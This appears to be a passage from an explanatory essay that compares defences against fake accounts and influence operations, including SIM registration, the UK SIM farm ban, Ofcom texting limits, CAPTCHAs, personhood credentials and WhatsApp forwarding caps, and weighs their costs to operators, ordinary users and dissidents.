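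A government can make phone numbers scarcer by requiring identification from anyone who buys a SIM card. Japan and Australia do this, which is partly why verification codes cost so much more there than in Britain. But an operator can usually register with a foreign number, so a national law mainly affects services that show users' numbers, such as WhatsApp. Registration also gives the state a record of who owns each number, which is a minor nuisance for most people but can put dissidents in serious danger.

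Britain has restricted the equipment instead. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a good reason. A SIM farm is a device that can use five or more SIM cards to make calls or to send and receive messages, and vendors of verification codes need something like it. The law exempts broadcasters, transport companies and firms that track freight, which use similar devices. The penalty is a fine, which is unlimited in England and Wales. The government planned to start the ban six months after the law passed, at the end of October, so it is too new to have shown results.

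People who answered the government's 2023 consultation expected a ban on SIM farms to raise the barrier to entry for criminals, according to the Home Office's *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud*. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that others doubt it will do much, because many scam calls seem to come from abroad. There is even more reason to doubt its effect on fake accounts, because if the ban raised the price of a verification code for a British number tenfold, to $1, an operator could still verify a Facebook account with a Russian number for 8 cents.

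Alongside the ban, Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026), a decision by the British communications regulator, limits messages. From January 18, 2027, mobile operators must limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM can send and automatically block any SIM that reaches the limit. Some operators had no limit, and others had one that was very high or reset after a short time. How often a limit resets matters as much as its size, since a limit of 100 texts that resets every hour allows 2,400 a day.

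Ofcom lets each operator choose its own limit. BT and VodafoneThree warned that scammers would find a published limit easier to get around, while Virgin Media O2 feared that scammers would move to the operator with the highest limit. Ofcom accepts that scammers may respond by acquiring more SIMs and SIM farms, so the two measures have to be used together. Ofcom excluded monthly contracts because customers usually have to pass a credit check and give personal details, which makes the contracts harder for scammers to use anonymously. The same check would also deter other people who want an anonymous phone.

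Ordinary customers could hit the limit by texting an unusually large number of friends and relatives, and the rules give them the right to challenge the block. Ofcom had planned to count only messages to more than one number, which would have exempted long conversations between two people. It dropped that condition because one company's systems could not apply it.

After January, it will be easier to judge whether these limits work. Ofcom estimates that British operators already block at least 600 million suspected scam texts a year, yet 40 percent of mobile users surveyed in February 2026 had received a suspicious message in the previous three months.

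### How a test of humanity became a price

CAPTCHAs rely on tasks that are easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out photographs of buses. Scammers got around them by hiring people. When a bot reaches a CAPTCHA, it sends the picture to a solving service, where a worker solves it, and the bot enters the answer on the site. The test correctly detects a person, but that person has nothing to do with the account.

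*How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) compared five of these services. Four advertised that people did all the solving, and they charged between $1.79 and $2.99 per thousand hCaptcha puzzles, a common type. The fifth used only AI and charged 60 cents. For another type, reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how trustworthy each visitor seems, prices were higher for workers with higher scores.

Solving a CAPTCHA for each of ten million comments would have cost an operator about $30,000 at the highest price for human solvers, or $6,000 with the AI service. Either amount would have added little to what human writers would have charged. An honest user who takes ten seconds per puzzle and values their time at $20 an hour loses 5.6 cents' worth on each one, roughly 19 times what the operator pays at the higher price.

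Software had already caught up with the workers. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) describes a program that solved the puzzles by recognizing objects in the pictures. The researchers also sent 500 puzzles to each of five services that used human workers. The program succeeded more often than two of the services and slightly less often than the other three, and it was more than 3.5 times as fast as the fastest. It cost almost nothing to run on the attacker's own computer.

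That program could solve only one type of puzzle, while general models that understand both text and images can attempt any of them. *COGNITION* (2025) found that such models solved many types for less than 10 cents per success, though a human service could charge far less for a common puzzle. Six harder types cost ten to a hundred times as much. An operator could still send those to a person, so even a puzzle that no machine can solve costs at most a few seconds of somebody's wages. Newer models have probably made some of the six cheaper to solve since the test in December 2025.

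A CAPTCHA also does not identify repeat solvers. One worker who solves a thousand puzzles looks like a thousand visitors, so even a CAPTCHA that no software could solve would not limit the number of accounts per person or messages per account. It adds a small cost to each account or message, but the platform does not receive that money.

### Identity documents and personhood credentials

A platform that asks for a passport or driving license can count people by the names on the documents. Some platforms also ask for a selfie with the document. Adler and colleagues object that AI can now fake such pictures, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. The platform also needs only to check that one person isn't posing as several, but it ends up with names, faces and addresses that a hacker could steal or a government could demand.

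Personhood credentials, a form of proof of personhood, would let a platform count each person's accounts without learning the person's name. Adler and colleagues base the idea on AI's inability to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office, and offers evidence that traces back to the physical world. It could be a tax number or a passport, or a scan of the person's body.
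2. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential. It then issues one to the person's phone and keeps as little information as it can.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The phone also gives the site a pseudonym. It could make one by hashing a secret number in the credential together with the site's name. The same phone always produces the same pseudonym for the same site, so the site can see that this person already has an account. The pseudonyms for two different sites look unrelated, and the issuer can't connect them either, even if it compares records with the sites.
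5. The credential expires after a time, and the holder has to show again that it belongs to them.

When a site bans a person's pseudonym, that person cannot return with a new account. At present, an operator whose account is removed pays for another phone code to open a new one.

The holder of a credential could let an AI agent run the account, so the credential does not show that a person wrote anything. Adler and colleagues consider this use legitimate if the site allows it. The agent would still be limited to one person's share of accounts and messages.

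They want several issuers to exist, each giving a person at most one credential, because a single issuer could shut someone out of the internet. But having several issuers weakens the limit on accounts. If a site accepts five issuers and allows three accounts for each credential, one person can have 15 accounts. If each account posts 20 comments a day, the ten employees from the first example could publish 3,000 comments a day instead of 200.

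Few people used such systems when the paper was written. Worldcoin, the largest similar system, announced six million sign-ups in July 2024, equal to about 0.2 percent of Facebook's users. Another, Proof of Humanity, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. The government of British Columbia was issuing a related credential. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind Worldcoin, but the paper does not endorse any particular system.

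### Rented, stolen and invented people

An operator who needs 4,990 more people can try to rent their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can open any number of accounts, much as CAPTCHA farms did. A limit on accounts per person makes each rented credential less useful, but renting could still be cheap. If people lent their credentials for $5 a month, the rent for an account that posts 20 times a day would add less than a cent to the cost of each of its 600 monthly posts. The rent would have to reach $264 a month to bring the cost of a post back to the 44 cents it cost with a human writer. With a limit of three posts a day, a rent of about $40 would be enough, but three posts is too few for many honest users.

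The price of a borrowed credential would depend on what the lender gives up. Someone who lends a credential for use on X can't open an account there, and a ban would shut that person out for good. A daily user of X would charge a lot for that, but someone who has never used X would lose nothing, so operators would look for lenders where few people use X.

Renting accounts brings back another risk of running a troll farm, because people who lend their credentials can talk. If each lender is as likely as an employee to expose the operation, using the same invented figure of 1 percent per year, the chance that none of 1,000 lenders does so in a year is about one in 23,000. The real risk is probably lower, since an operator could tell lenders that the accounts are for advertising, leaving them little to expose.

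A government does not need to pay outsiders to get around these limits. China's officials already post as part of their jobs, and enough of them could share the work to stay under any limit that ordinary users would accept.

Renewal is the main defense against theft. If credentials last three months and thefts happen evenly over that time, a stolen one works for six weeks on average. The owner could also report the theft and ask the issuer to cancel the credential. But an issuer that replaces lost credentials too readily lets people sell one, report it missing and collect another.

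The cryptography doesn't stop an issuer from lying. An issuer could create credentials for people who do not exist, and the system's privacy would keep a site from examining the person behind a proof. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits. A site could also compare the number of accounts from one issuer with the population it serves. That would expose a country of five million people with six million accounts, but a country with 20 million genuine users could add a million false ones undetected. If the government that issues the credentials also runs influence operations, the site would have to either accept the false people or refuse the real ones.

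### People without papers and people who need to hide

When Adler and colleagues wrote, about 850 million people had no official identity document and 3.3 billion had no official digital identity for use online. Refugees may find documents especially hard to obtain and keep. Issuers that don't rely on government papers could reach some of these people, but body scans raise other objections, and some governments have restricted Worldcoin over how it collected data. Frequent renewal protects against theft but adds work for older people and anyone else who finds the technology difficult.

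For a dissident, a credential that works as designed is much safer than an identity document, because neither the site nor the issuer learns who wrote a post. But a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics, or block the hardware the system needs. If most people on a site have credentials, readers may treat anyone without one as a bot, so withholding credentials can discredit critics whom the government can't silence. Web browsers also reveal details that can identify a user even when the credential does not. A dishonest site could trick users into uploading a passport by claiming that their credentials need renewal.

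A limit of one account per person is a risk to people who keep two. A teacher with one account under her own name and another where she criticizes the government would have to give one up or put the criticism under her name. Adler and colleagues point out that a site could instead allow three accounts per credential without being able to link them to one another. That would protect the teacher, but it would also triple the number of accounts an operator could run with each rented credential.

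People may also stay silent because they don't believe the promise that their posts can't be traced. Few can check a zero-knowledge proof themselves, and someone who risks prison for a post has good reason not to rely on a government's assurance.

### Rate limits and waiting periods

Limits on messages per account are much easier to introduce than limits on accounts per person because they don't require anyone's identity. A rate limit sets how many times an account may post in an hour or a day. If it is high enough, most people never notice it. But persistent fake accounts, such as those Two Six Technologies followed, already post slowly to look human, so a limit set for human users would not affect them.

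A waiting period prevents new accounts from posting for a few days. It mostly affects operators who open accounts in batches and lose them quickly. An operator that loses 1,000 accounts a day and faces a seven-day wait has to keep 7,000 in reserve, a one-time cost of $700 at 10 cents each. The wait's main value is probably that it gives the platform a week to find the accounts before they do any harm. If the platform finds half of them in that week, the operator has to buy twice as many.

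A waiting period for new accounts hardly affects operators who plan ahead, because they can open accounts long before they need them or buy older ones. But someone who opens an account to describe a flood or a police shooting has to wait until most people have stopped paying attention.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

Forwarding caps restrict readers who pass a message on, rather than its original sender. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so the company can't read them and remove the false ones, but it can limit how many chats a user forwards a message to at a time. It cut that limit from 256 to 20 and then to five, after false rumors had spread during elections in Brazil and India. On April 7, 2020, it began limiting messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus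 misinformation* (2020).

The table illustrates the effect a cap can have on the number of new forwarders that each forwarder creates. It assumes that every chat is a group of 100 people, nobody belongs to more than one, and each reader decides once whether to forward a message.

| Readers who forward the message | One chat | Five chats | 20 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
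| 1 in 100 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

A message dies out when the number is below 1. Cutting the cap from 20 chats to five would therefore stop the less exciting message. The more exciting one would keep growing, but more slowly, and with a cap of one chat it would barely sustain itself.

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, studied the question with real networks. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections in 2018 and 2019, and tracked 784,000 different images. The groups had almost 390,000 members in all. They connected two groups whenever somebody belonged to both, and then simulated a false message on the resulting network with a model from the study of epidemics.

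The simulation starts with one randomly chosen user who forwards a message to as many groups as the cap allows. Each person in those groups then has some chance of forwarding it too. The researchers ran the model with caps of 5, 20 and 256 groups. Lower caps slowed the message by about a factor of ten, and by up to a hundred compared with the cap of 256. They did not stop it, and a highly viral message still reached the whole network quickly.

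That result depends partly on the model. In its basic version nobody ever loses interest, so a message has unlimited time to reach everyone, and a cap can only delay it. De Freitas Melo and colleagues also tried a version in which the message expires. With a cap of five, it needed to last about 100 rounds to expose more than half of the users and about 150 to infect nearly all of them. So a delay can reduce a message's reach if interest fades first, as it usually does. About 80 percent of the real images disappeared from the groups within two days. But when the researchers matched the simulation to the speed at which Indian users had shared images, 60 percent of users saw the message within 200 minutes, even with the cap of five.

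The researchers covered only public groups, and most WhatsApp conversations are private. A message would probably spread more slowly between families than between political groups full of strangers, although the researchers cite evidence that messages pass from public groups into private ones.

WhatsApp's own figures suggest a large effect. The company said that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 percent two weeks after the one-chat limit, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Gadgets 360, an Indian technology site, reported that the earlier limit of five had reduced forwarding by 25 percent worldwide. Nobody outside the company could check either number, and there was no comparison group without the limit. Some of the 70 percent may have kept spreading without the label, because users can copy a message and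 paste it into other chats, and WhatsApp would presumably treat the copy as new. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the missing messages were false.

Forwarding caps work particularly well against influence operations that rely on real people to spread their stories for free, as Storm-1516 does. A credential would not hold back such an operation, but a cap does slow the people sharing its stories. Caps do much less against an operator with its own accounts, which can use software to copy and paste instead of forwarding.

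### Who bears the cost

| Measure | Operator with a budget | Ordinary user | Dissident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | About 10 cents an account on X or Instagram | Needs a phone | The number may lead to a name |
| SIM registration | $3 to $5 for a local number, or pennies for a foreign one | Shows identification once | The state knows who owns the number |
| Identity document | Faked or purchased documents | Hands over data that may leak | The platform knows the name, and others may obtain it |
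| CAPTCHA | A fraction of a cent for common types | A few seconds each time | The same few seconds |
| Personhood credential | Rent for each extra person | Enrollment and renewal | Little if the issuer is honest, but the issuer may refuse |
| Message limit | More accounts | Nothing below the limit | Cut off while reporting live |
| Waiting period | A reserve of older accounts | One delay | A delay when timing matters most |
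| Forwarding cap | Software that copies messages | A few extra taps | Warnings spread more slowly |

The measures that raise an operator's costs the most require identifying people, and they can also harm dissidents the most. The personhood credential is the one serious attempt to avoid this trade-off. It would also work best with a message limit, because it is the only measure in the table that counts people without identifying them.

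A platform could soften the effect on people without credentials by letting them post a little, for example three times a day instead of the 20 allowed with a credential. An operator could exploit this, like any free allowance, by buying more accounts. To prevent that, the platform would have to show posts from unverified accounts to fewer people or let users hide them altogether. A refugee with no papers, or a dissident who was refused a credential, could then post but would have very few readers.
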